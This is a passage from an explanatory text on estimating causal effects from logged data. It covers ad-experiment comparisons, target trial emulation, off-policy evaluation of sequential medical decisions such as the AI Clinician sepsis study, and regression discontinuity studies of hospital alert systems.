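| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment with double machine learning came closer to the truth than a raw comparison in about four out of five cases, but it removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome. Both methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, perhaps because many of them would have bought anyway.

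Gordon and colleagues call this a data problem more than a model problem. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad, and the result depends partly on the user's estimated chance of responding at that moment. To reconstruct who saw an ad, analysts would need data on what determined whether the ad entered each auction, whether it won, and whether the user scrolled far enough to see it. Platforms typically don't keep all of this data because they run billions of auctions a day. The 5,000 features described users rather than auctions, mostly as the users were before the campaign.

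This diagnosis is plausible, but Gordon and colleagues couldn't test it without the missing data. A 2021 study by Tunuguntla, which they cite, gives it some support. Tunuguntla built a bidding system that kept the details of each bid, and used those details to recover the result of an experiment. According to the disclosures in *Close Enough?*, two of the three researchers worked for Facebook for three hours a week to get access to the data, and the third worked for its parent company and owned stock.

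When software chooses partly at random, better logging can remove the problem. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes storing what a user saw alongside something else the algorithm could have shown, with the relative probability of the two. It proves that such records identify certain average effects even when hidden factors influence both what users like and what the algorithm considers showing them. The paging software's saved propensities serve a similar purpose for its lottery. They wouldn't help with pages that nurses send by hand, because nobody can log the probability of a nurse's decision.

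### Closer matches in software and medicine

Observational estimates have come closer to experimental results elsewhere. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tried to recover the experiment's results from data on the users who had a choice. They succeeded for a general measure of performance, after dropping computers whose users were very unlikely to adopt the feature, tuning their models on held-out data and averaging many of them. The worst-fitting models did no better than a raw comparison.

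No method accurately estimated the feature's effect on the problem it was meant to affect. The best estimate was a 54% fall, and the true fall was 43%. Young and Dillon suspect a missing factor, because the recorded characteristics predicted this outcome barely better than chance among computers with the feature switched on.

Sensitivity analysis made the biased estimate look more robust than the accurate one. To bring the biased estimate to zero, a hidden factor would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome, compared with 1.3% for the accurate estimate. The biased estimate looked robust because the true effect was large, and only a very strong factor could reduce a large effect to zero. Such a test can support the claim that an effect exists without showing that its size is right. Young and Dillon therefore advise testing against values other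 than zero, such as the cost of the treatment.

In medicine, researchers often use *target trial emulation*. They write down who would enter a trial, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and what it would measure, and then apply this plan to existing records. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 emulations of real trials, nearly all of drugs. The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' results was 0.58 overall, and 0.83 among the 62 emulations that followed the trial's design most closely. On average, the emulations did not clearly overstate or understate effects.

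In 79% of the pairs, the difference between the emulation and the trial was small enough to be due to chance. At Facebook, double machine learning met that standard in only 25% of comparisons. The gap overstates medicine's advantage, because experiments with millions of users can detect much smaller errors. But estimating a lift of 24% when the true lift is 5% is still a large error.

Many of the remaining differences in medicine may have little to do with hidden confounding. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) examined 29 trials and their emulations from an earlier project. Three features accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance: treatment that started in hospital, where insurance records don't show it; trials that made patients stop an existing drug; and drugs that act slowly, which patients in ordinary care often stop taking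 too soon. In such cases the trial and the emulation measure slightly different effects. But the analysis searched 1,024 combinations of features to explain 29 differences, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis.

Medicine's better record is probably due partly to how treatments are chosen. Facebook's system shows ads partly to people it predicts will respond, while a doctor may choose between two similar drugs for reasons unrelated to the patient's prospects. *Emulating the LEADER trial in China* makes use of this. The original trial compared a diabetes drug with a placebo, but the emulation compared it with another class of diabetes drug considered neutral for the heart. However, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a well-matched comparison drug and closer agreement between emulation and trial, so this explanation remains unproven.

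Selection probably makes the medical results look better than they are, too. The earlier project chose trials that looked feasible to emulate, and every emulation in Wang and colleagues' review was done after the trial's results were published. They cite a review of 16 cases in which the observational study came first. Those studies, which used routine health data but not necessarily this method, markedly overstated the benefits. A hospital that wants to judge a new paging rule also has no trial result to aim for. Its nurses' choices also look more like Facebook's than like a choice between two drugs, because nurses page in response to how a patient seems to be doing.

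### When a biased estimate still leads to the right decision

An estimate can be badly wrong and still lead to the right choice. On the ward, the new rule would add pages for 100 high-risk patients and lose about three good outcomes among low-risk patients. It is worth adopting if paging raises the rate of good outcomes among those 100 patients by more than about 3 percentage points. The estimate from the log is 20 points. Even if the true figure is only half that, the rule is still worth adopting.

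Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, turn this into a general argument. They compare a model trained on a large but confounded log with one trained on a small randomised experiment. Let h be the true effect for some kind of person, and τ the threshold above which treatment is worthwhile. The margin m is h − τ, and b is the true effect minus the average estimate from the log. If γ is the variance of the log's estimate divided by that of the experiment's, and both estimates are roughly normally distributed, the log leads to fewer wrong decisions when

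b/m < 1 − √γ.

With the ward's threshold of 3 points, three invented cases show how this works.

| True effect | Average estimate from the log | b/m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | −1.4 | The bias makes the right choice more likely |
| 10 points | 6 points | 0.57 | The log beats the experiment if it has more than about five times as many patients |
| 0 points | 20 points | 6.7 | The log leads to the wrong choice, and more records make this more certain |

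The bottom row is the ward with the hidden trait. Nothing in the log distinguishes it from the top row, since b and m both depend on the true effect. The analysts can work out that the rule remains worthwhile unless bias accounts for more than 17 of the 20 points, or 85% of the estimate. They then need to judge whether the nurses' choices could have created that much bias.

Fernández-Loría and Provost tested their argument on 7,700 partly simulated datasets. The model trained on confounded data often did at least as well as the one trained on experimental data when the experiment was small and the bias moderate. When the bias cancelled out the average effect and both datasets were the same size, the confounded model did at least as well in only 1.2% of cases.

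They also used records of nearly 14 million people from an experiment by the advertising company Criteo. The ads raised the share of people who visited a website by 1.03 percentage points. The researchers created confounding by removing some users according to the best predictor of visits and deleting that predictor. A raw comparison of the remaining users put the increase at 4.08 points. Even so, a model trained on the confounded data was generally better at choosing whom to target than one trained on experimental data from 50,000 users, except when the budget covered only a small fraction of users. This was a fairly mild test, because the remaining features were related to the deleted one and let the model correct part of the bias.

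To choose whom to target with a fixed budget, an advertiser only needs to rank people correctly by how much they benefit. It will pick the right people even if everyone's estimate is too high. At Microsoft, Young and Dillon found that the estimates ranked groups of computers in the same order as the experiment did, although every group's estimate was too large.

Fernández-Loría and Provost prove that, under certain conditions, confounded estimates still rank people correctly by how much a treatment helps them. In one such case, most people of every kind get the treatment, and those more likely to get it would have better outcomes than others without it and also gain more from it. The proof also requires that recorded features don't counteract this pattern. They suggest checks for these conditions, but say that passing them doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. One check is whether the propensities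 are all above one half or all below it. The ward fails this check because the propensity is 0.75 for high-risk patients and 0.25 for low-risk patients, so this argument does not support the claim that pages help high-risk patients more.

Ranking the options correctly is not enough to decide whether to act at all. An advertiser who breaks even at a lift of 10% would lose money on a campaign with a true lift of 5%, but an estimate of 24% would make it look profitable. The hospital has the same problem with paging, because it has to know whether the benefit exceeds 3 points.

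Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest using a small experiment to check decisions based on a confounded model, even if the experiment is too small to train a better model. If the hospital randomly assigned 200 high-risk patients, half to a page and half to no page, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a benefit of 20 points from none, but not to tell whether an estimated benefit of 5 points is really above the threshold.

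## Evaluating policies that make a chain of decisions

So far, the hospital's analysts have counted one decision per patient. But the tool scores each patient again every few hours, and early decisions affect later ones. A page at noon may lead to treatment that lowers the score at four o'clock. To judge a new rule, the analysts have to predict how patients would do if the tool followed the rule at every check.

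### Why few records match a long plan

Weighting still works in principle. Each decision has its own weight, and the weight of the whole record is the product:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ).

Here T is the number of decisions and hₜ is everything recorded up to decision t. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) explain in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that the weighted outcomes average to the target policy's value if there is overlap and no hidden confounding at any step.

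Suppose the tool tosses a fair coin at each of ten checks to decide whether to page. The hospital wants to evaluate one fixed plan, such as paging at the first three checks and never afterwards. A record matches that plan with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In a log of 10,000 stays, about ten records match. Each of these has a weight of 1,024 and the rest have zero, so the effective sample size is about ten. One more death among those ten patients would lower the estimated share of good outcomes by 0.10. With 20 checks, only about one record in a million would match, and the log would probably contain none.

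The loss is much smaller if the two rules mostly agree. If the old rule has a 90% chance of doing what the new one would do at each check, 35% of records match after ten checks and 12% after twenty. Weighting can therefore still help evaluate modest changes to current practice.

Errors in the propensities multiply too. Suppose analysts have to estimate them and each estimate is 10% too low. After ten steps, a matching record's weight is nearly three times what it should be.

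### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids multiplying weights. It estimates q(x, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation x and following the target policy from then on. The reward is a number that measures how good the results are, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, describe FQE as a sequence of ordinary prediction problems:

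1. Cut each record into transitions. A transition consists of a situation x, the action a, the reward r that followed immediately, and the next situation x′.
2. Fit a model q̂₁ that predicts r from x and a.
3. For each transition, calculate y = r + γ q̂₁(x′, π(x′)), where π(x′) is the action the target policy would take next, whatever the staff really did. The discount γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count slightly less. Fit a new model q̂₂ that predicts y from x and a.
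4. Repeat step 3, each time using the latest model, until the predictions reach back over the longest record.
5. Average the final model's predictions over patients' first situations, with the action the target policy would take there.

For example, suppose the ward checks each patient twice, and the new rule pages for high-risk patients only. As in the pilot, 80% of patients at high risk at the second check do well with a page, and 88% of those at low risk do well without one. Among patients who were at high risk at the first check and got a page, half are still at high risk at the second, so their value under the new rule is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84. Among patients who started at low risk and got no page, one in ten has moved to high risk, so their value is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.872. If 40% of patients start at high risk, the new rule's value is 0.859.

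The estimate of 0.84 uses every high-risk patient with a page at the first check, including those for whom the tool did not follow the new rule at the second. Weighting would discard those patients. FQE can keep them because it joins the first part of one patient's stay to the second part of another's, so its estimates vary less.

In exchange, the analysts must assume that x contains everything about the past that affects the future. That may be false on the ward, because a patient who is still at high risk after a page may be sicker than one who has just become high-risk. If only 60% of patients who are still at high risk do well with a second page, the true value for patients who start at high risk is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.74, not 0.84. More records won't correct this error unless x also includes the earlier page and score.

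The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true values, because an error in one round carries into the targets for the next. FQE still needs overlap at each step, and hidden confounding still biases it.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest checking how much the estimate changes when analysts remove a single transition. If the change is large, clinicians can judge whether that transition is typical or a recording error. Sometimes an influential transition leads to a situation in which no similar patient in the log received the action the target policy would take next. The researchers then consider the policy impossible to evaluate from those data, whatever the clinicians think. They also warn that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right.

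### The AI Clinician

A well-known attempt to evaluate a long chain of medical decisions is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). It presented the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The software used *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for finding a policy that earns the most reward over a series of decisions.

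The team trained it on 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, and defined 25 combinations of doses. The reward was +100 for a patient who survived for 90 days and −100 for one who died. They excluded anything doctors had rarely done, to keep the recommendations close to normal practice.

They estimated the policy's value with self-normalised weighting. From 500 candidate models, they chose the one with the best lower confidence limit on held-out Boston data, then tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give roughly the doses the policy recommended. Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre linked to the team, reported in a news item that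 the system matched or beat the doctor's decision 98% of the time. Logs can't confirm this for individual decisions, because each record holds the outcome of only the dose that was given.

The number of decisions per record was a serious problem. Records in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. In the test data, patients received close to the recommended dose of fluids only about 36% of the time. If agreement at each step were independent, fewer than one record in a million would match the recommendations at all 14 steps. The team therefore evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions otherwise. No record then has a weight of zero, but each disagreement divides a record's weight by roughly 2,400, other things being equal, so a few close matches can still dominate the estimate.

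The result also depended on how the team modelled the doctors' behaviour. When they kept the AI policy fixed and modelled the doctors in 500 different ways, the AI policy's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in only 66% of cases.

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone also scored higher than the doctors in most runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the weighting evaluates this policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They added that the AI policy was very different, since it gave more vasopressors than doctors did.

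This shows that the AI policy didn't get its high score by withholding drugs, but also that the estimator can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors. A milder version of the same problem could have raised the AI policy's score if patients whose treatment matched its advice for many hours were less ill than others in the same group. That difference could also explain the lower mortality among patients with matching doses.

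Komorowski and colleagues also reported in their reply that simulated patients in their model died at nearly the same rate as real ones, 22.47% against 22.5%. This tests the model under the doctors' policy, which the log covers well, but gives little information about treatments the doctors seldom chose. They also agreed with Jeter that four-hour blocks are coarse. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and had already called for clinical trials in the original paper.

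Some prospective work followed. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed the software against four defined clinical hazards. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the software at two British health service trusts without showing the results to the doctors on duty. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a further study that would put the software at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a randomised trial. The copy of the registration in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

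Researchers have also tested how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* had physicians assess six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward, with both safe and unsafe recommendations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes that AI advice significantly shifted treatment decisions in earlier written scenarios. The 2018 estimate assumed that doctors follow the policy 99% of the time, but treatment in a real hospital would reflect some mixture of the software's advice and the doctors' own judgement.

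In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), who include the system's first author, point out that earlier decisions shape the outcomes in such records. They add that using these records means assuming sepsis is reversible, which biases models towards more aggressive treatment, even though some patients are dying of other conditions.

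### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) shows how a statistically strong result can disappear even with only two decisions per patient. The study used a registry of stroke patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals, and its main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. Doctors chose among six drug combinations to prevent further clots, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

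Rhee first compared five families of algorithms on a common reward, and none produced evidence of an improvement over the doctors. The next stage used one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, with different definitions of the reward. FQE gave these estimates of how much better the learned policy was than the doctors' policy:

| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
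| The same, with a penalty for getting worse in the first 72 hours | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus baseline prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both minus baseline prognosis | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus baseline prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

To remove the effect of baseline prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts known before treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. The new reward was the difference between actual and predicted disability, so it was positive for a patient who did better than expected, even one who was still badly disabled.

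Rhee's explanation is that disability after three months depends mostly on how severe the stroke was, and that severity also influences which drugs doctors choose. Differences in severity then look like benefits of treatment in the evaluation. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*.

Patients' prognosis on arrival is the same whichever policy the hospital follows, so subtracting it from the reward changes both policies' values by the same amount. An accurate estimate of the difference between them should therefore not change. The estimate fell, which suggests that the original evaluation had not fully separated severity from treatment. The value model may have fitted poorly, or it may have lacked some relevant facts, since it used only 421. But the corrected reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which could account for part of the fall.

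The estimates were also unstable. When prognosis was removed from three-month disability but the penalty for early worsening was left unchanged, the estimate fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065, which would mean the learned policy was worse than the doctors. Correcting the penalty as well brought it to +0.0025. The apparent gain was always small. One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167 in these units, so +0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point.

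Weighting was not a usable alternative. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was nearly 10¹⁵. Two decisions were enough to cause this because some treatments were rare and the learned policy's choices often differed from the doctors' choices.

Rhee also compared FQE's estimates with the values that the learning algorithms assigned to their own policies. In about 450 training runs, the algorithms' estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. One likely reason is that a learning algorithm picks the action with the highest estimated value, and so tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. FQE avoids this selection because it evaluates a fixed policy. The true values are unknown, so the comparison does not show how far the algorithms' estimates exceed them.

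### Why the E-value missed the problem

The error in the gain of +0.0101 came from how the evaluation handled severity, which was a recorded factor. The gain's E-value of 18.37 would usually mean that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could explain the result, but an E-value doesn't test whether an evaluation handled the recorded factors correctly.

The E-value was also much less impressive than it looks. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, but the study had a difference between two policy values, so Rhee converted it with the formula RR = exp(gain/standard error). This measures the estimate's precision rather than the size of the effect. A gain of about 0.06 points became a risk ratio of more than 9. Under other assumptions about the standard error, the same gain had an E-value of 36 or 302. Rhee describes the conversion as non-standard and treats the results as upper bounds.

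Rhee proposes six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Report FQE. If the direct estimate is at least twice as large, don't rely on the direct estimate alone.
2. Use weighting only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the number of patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be, and treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient.
4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and estimate the gain again. Check that the prognosis model predicts well and doesn't use treatment as an input.
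5. Compare the result with causal methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
6. Test whether differences between groups of patients are stable, and treat them as ideas for a trial.

For the fifth check, Rhee used separate outcome models for patients with and without a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Removing the effect of prognosis cut the estimated benefit by 75%, or by 90% among patients who had a reasonable chance of either treatment. A direct analysis found no significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes for any of the three treatment comparisons. Rhee also notes that the 2018 AI Clinician paper and two other widely cited medical studies did not report FQE.

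The checklist comes from this one registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Nearly all the recorded facts stayed the same between the two decisions, so the study is a weak test of longer chains. Rhee tested the corrected rewards with only one algorithm.

The correction may also remove some real benefit. If doctors choose treatment largely based on baseline facts, a model that predicts outcomes from those facts also captures part of the treatment's effect. Rhee estimates that this could hide up to 27% of a true effect. Allowing for it would raise the estimate from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still less than 3% of one point on the disability scale. The study can't rule out benefits that small.

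### Hidden confounding at one step or at every step

Severity was recorded in Korea, but the factor that matters is often unrecorded. Namkoong and colleagues show that an unrecorded factor's effect on a chain of decisions depends on how many of the decisions it influences. They limit the factor's strength with Γ, as in Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis, but apply the limit to each decision separately.

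In their example, a hidden coin toss decides whether a person will do well, and the actions have no effect. At each step, the logging policy takes action 1 with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) if the person will do well and 1/(1 + √Γ) if not. After T steps, the ratio of good to bad outcomes among people who always received action 1 is Γ^(T/2).

With Γ at 2 and a single decision, this ratio is 1.41, so 59% of people with action 1 do well, when the true rate is 50%. With ten decisions, the ratio is 32, and the estimates are 97% for always taking action 1 and 3% for never taking it. The two policies are equally good, so a modest bias at each step has produced nearly the largest possible error in comparing them, and more records would not reduce it.

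Researchers can still calculate useful upper and lower bounds on a policy's value if hidden confounding affects only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of antibiotics for suspected sepsis. A doctor may base the first decision partly on something unrecorded, such as signs of undiagnosed heart failure, but the team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements.

The team tested this on simulated sepsis patients, comparing a policy that gave antibiotics at the start with one that didn't. They generated the data with Γ at 5 for the first decision. Using their bounds, they could tell which policy was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. With a simpler method, which multiplied or divided each outcome's weight by Γ, they could do so only up to 1.75. Overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps, even in the simulation.

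These bounds would not suit the paging ward if nurses can page by hand at any time, because the same hidden factor may influence every decision. For example, a nurse who sees at noon that a patient looks frightened can see it again at four o'clock. The bounds would be more useful for a hospital where a doctor decides once whether to monitor a patient closely and a fixed protocol decides everything afterwards.

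### When covering every state is not enough

Even without hidden confounding, a log can include every state and every action many times and still contain very little information about a long plan. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, September 2026) proves this, with computer-checked proofs of the main results.

In a simple example, a traveller moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step the traveller can continue in the same lane, or take a gate to the upper or lower lane. The chance of winning the reward is 25% for a traveller who ends in one lane and 75% for one who ends in the other. The only unknown is which lane a traveller enters by choosing "continue" at the first step. The target policy always continues, so its value is either 0.25 or 0.75.

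The logging policy chooses every action with a probability of at least one in six, and travellers are often in both lanes. But as soon as a traveller takes a gate, the gate determines the lane and erases the information about the first step. Only records with no gates help to answer the question. The logging policy continues with probability 1/3 at the first step and 2/3 at each later one, as long as the traveller hasn't used a gate. With H stages, the share of useful records is therefore

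p = (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2).

This is about 15% for four stages and one in 22,000 for 24 stages. To choose correctly between the two possible values 90% of the time, an analyst needs at least 43 records if there are four stages and 143,982 if there are 24, even with the best possible method and full knowledge of everything else about the corridor.

FQE can't avoid this by joining parts of different records, because the log doesn't record which lane a traveller was in at the point where the parts join. If the log recorded the lane just after the first step, four records would be enough for any number of stages.

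Jajoo built the corridor as a worst case, and doesn't suggest that ordinary logs are this uninformative. The result depends on a partly hidden state and a logging policy whose choices depend on what it did earlier. Both are common in hospitals, where records leave out part of a patient's condition and doctors take account of previous treatment. Trying the target policy itself would also solve the problem in the corridor, since every new record would be useful and seven would be enough for any number of stages.

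## Using cut-offs and phased roll-outs as natural experiments

If a rule always triggers a page at a score of 60 or above and never below it, no score has both paged and unpaged patients, so analysts can't reweight the records to evaluate another rule. But they can compare patients just above and just below the cut-off, who are almost the same. A patient who scores 60 may differ from one who scores 59 by only a couple of heartbeats a minute, yet only the first triggers a page. If outcomes are abruptly better from 60 upwards, the page is the most likely cause.

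*Regression discontinuity* measures that jump. It can work even when the log leaves out something important, such as how patients looked. Patients who look grey and frightened should be about as common at 59 as at 60.

### How to measure a jump

Suppose for now that the invented hospital's tool has no lottery, and pages for every score of 60 or more and for no others. Comparing all paged patients with all unpaged ones would not show the effect of paging, because the paged ones are sicker. A narrower comparison can also mislead. If bad outcomes become one percentage point more common with each point of the score, and a page makes them five percentage points less common, patients scoring 60 to 64 will do no better than patients scoring 55 to 59, because their extra risk cancels out the benefit of the page.

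Analysts therefore fit a separate line to the outcomes on each side and compare the two lines at the cut-off. With c for the cut-off and h for the width of the window on each side, they choose α and β to minimise

Σᵢ (1 − |xᵢ − c|/h) × (yᵢ − α − β(xᵢ − c))²,

where xᵢ is a patient's score, yᵢ is the outcome, and the sum covers patients on one side within h points of the cut-off. The first factor gives patients less weight the further they are from the cut-off. α is the estimated outcome at the cut-off itself, so the effect of a page is α from the upper side minus α from the lower side.

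In a wide window, a straight line may fit the data badly, and a bend can look like a jump. In a narrow window, a few patients can decide the result. Software can pick a width that balances these errors, but analysts should also try other widths and report the results.

The method fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off a patient falls on. A worried nurse might record a slightly faster breathing rate to push a score from 59 to 60 and get help. The group just above the cut-off would then include more patients nurses were worried about. There would also be too few scores of 59 and too many of 60, which analysts can check for with the McCrary test.

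Analysts can also run the same regression on negative controls, such as patients' ages and earlier illnesses, which should not jump at a score of 60. If they can calculate what the scores would have been before the tool went live, they can run it on outcomes from that period too, which should also show no jump. A jump in those earlier outcomes would suggest that something else happens at 60, such as an older ward rule that calls for hourly checks.

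The hospital's real tool does have a lottery, so it pages for one in five patients just below 60 and for everyone just above. Crossing the cut-off raises the chance of a page by 80 percentage points instead of 100. Suppose the lines show bad outcomes falling from 16% to 12% at the cut-off. The estimated effect of a page is then

(12% − 16%) / (1.0 − 0.2) = −5 percentage points.

Statisticians call this version *fuzzy* regression discontinuity. It assumes that crossing the cut-off affects patients only through the page and never makes a page less likely. The estimate applies only to patients who get a page because they crossed the cut-off, and it can be very noisy. At a score of 40, where the chance of a page rises from 0 to 0.2, analysts would divide the jump in outcomes by 0.2, which multiplies the sampling error in that jump by five.

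### Deterioration alerts at Stanford and kidney alerts in Wales

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a real system much like the paging tool. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of getting suddenly worse. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist. The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

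Wales has a simpler alert, which uses no machine learning. Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury*. The alert is based on creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. Laboratory software compares each new result with the patient's baseline and issues an alert if creatinine has risen by 50%. A second rule, based on the absolute rise over 48 hours, can trigger an alert even below the 50% cut-off, so the researchers needed a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

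| | Stanford | Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score of 65 from a statistical model | Creatinine 50% above baseline |
| What staff get | Alert to nurse and doctor, with a joint checklist | Text under the test result; in one of eight health boards, also a phone call and a checklist |
| Patients | 9,938, of whom 963 were within 7 points of the threshold | 861,494 hospital encounters, though only those near the threshold enter the estimate |
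| Effect on deaths, in percentage points | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6), in hospital | +1.31 (−3.07 to 4.74), within a year |
| Effect on other main outcome | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8), escalations | +0.13 (−3.82 to 4.21), emergency visits and admissions within 180 days |

Both studies passed the usual checks. At Stanford, scores did not bunch at 65, and patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly there. The hospital had also calculated scores silently before the launch and on other wards. Among 1,731 patients scored this way, escalations rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points at the threshold. In Wales, the alerts had no apparent effect on new cancer diagnoses or on whether patients kept taking statins, neither of which a kidney alert should influence. Records from before the alerts existed showed no significant jump either.

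The Stanford result is still fragile. Gallo and colleagues used a window of 7 points instead of the 6.09 suggested by software, because they thought one outlying point was exaggerating the effect. This lowered the estimate from 11.9 points to 10.4. The estimates pointed towards a benefit with every window they tried, but the interval included zero when the window was wider than 9 points.

Choosing which score to use is also difficult. The software calculates a new one every 15 minutes, but the method needs one per patient, so the researchers took the highest score before any escalation or death. An alert might change that number. If quick treatment keeps a patient's highest score at 66 when it would otherwise have reached 75, the group just above the threshold will contain sicker people than the group just below. This would make the alerts look less helpful than they were. The researchers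 saw no sign of it, but the test on silent scores can't rule it out, because no alerts went out to change anything.

Escalations also depend partly on staff decisions. After a nurse and a doctor have met at the bedside, they may see less need to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is no better off. A fall in calls and transfers is therefore weaker evidence of better health than a fall in deaths would be, though it still helps a busy hospital.

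Xie and colleagues' interval doesn't quite support their conclusion that the Welsh alerts had no effect on survival. About 30% of hospital patients just below the threshold died within a year, and the data are compatible with alerts preventing 3 deaths per 100 patients, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile. The alerts did change some paperwork and follow-up. For example, the share of hospital patients with a recorded diagnosis of kidney injury rose from 16% to about 22%.

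### Why the results may differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither detected an effect on deaths, and the Welsh study didn't measure the kind of escalations that decreased at Stanford.

There is evidence against crediting the more sophisticated software. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters and found that NEWS, which staff can work out without a computer, identified deteriorating patients better than Epic's index did.

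What staff do after an alert is a more likely explanation. Gallo and colleagues stress that they evaluated the model, the alert and the joint checklist as one package. A line of text under a blood result is much easier to ignore. But making an alert harder to ignore doesn't always improve patients' outcomes. In the Welsh health board where the laboratory also telephoned, staff recorded more diagnoses and repeated more blood tests, but outcomes were no different.

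Timing may also matter. Stanford chose its threshold to predict trouble 6 to 18 hours ahead, while the kidney alert reports an injury that a blood test has already found. But in the comparison of six scores, Epic's index gave a median warning of only one hour at the high-risk threshold, so Stanford's staff may have had less time than planned.

Finally, the Stanford result could be partly luck. It comes from four wards of one hospital, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. A repeat of the study elsewhere could easily find a smaller effect.

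### Moving the threshold

A jump at 60 measures the effect of a page only on patients who score about 60. Patients with much higher scores may look so ill that nurses would come anyway, and patients with much lower scores may have little that a page could prevent.

How far the result extends depends on how quickly the effect changes with the score. Suppose a page prevents 5 bad outcomes per 100 patients at a score of 60, and analysts assume that this number changes by at most 0.4 per point of the score. At 58, a page would prevent between 4.2 and 5.8. At 50, it would prevent between 1 and 9. At 30, the range runs from 17 bad outcomes prevented to 7 caused, so analysts couldn't tell whether a page helps or harms. As with the Lipschitz bounds for untried actions, the assumed limit largely determines the range, and data from a cut-off at 60 can't confirm that limit.

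The hospital wants to page for everyone who scores 50 or more. The jump at 60 is good evidence about patients who score 58 or 59, but weak evidence about those who score 50. The hospital's lottery provides evidence across that range because it already pages for some of those patients. The new rule would end the lottery but create a sharp cut-off at 50, where analysts could keep measuring the effect.

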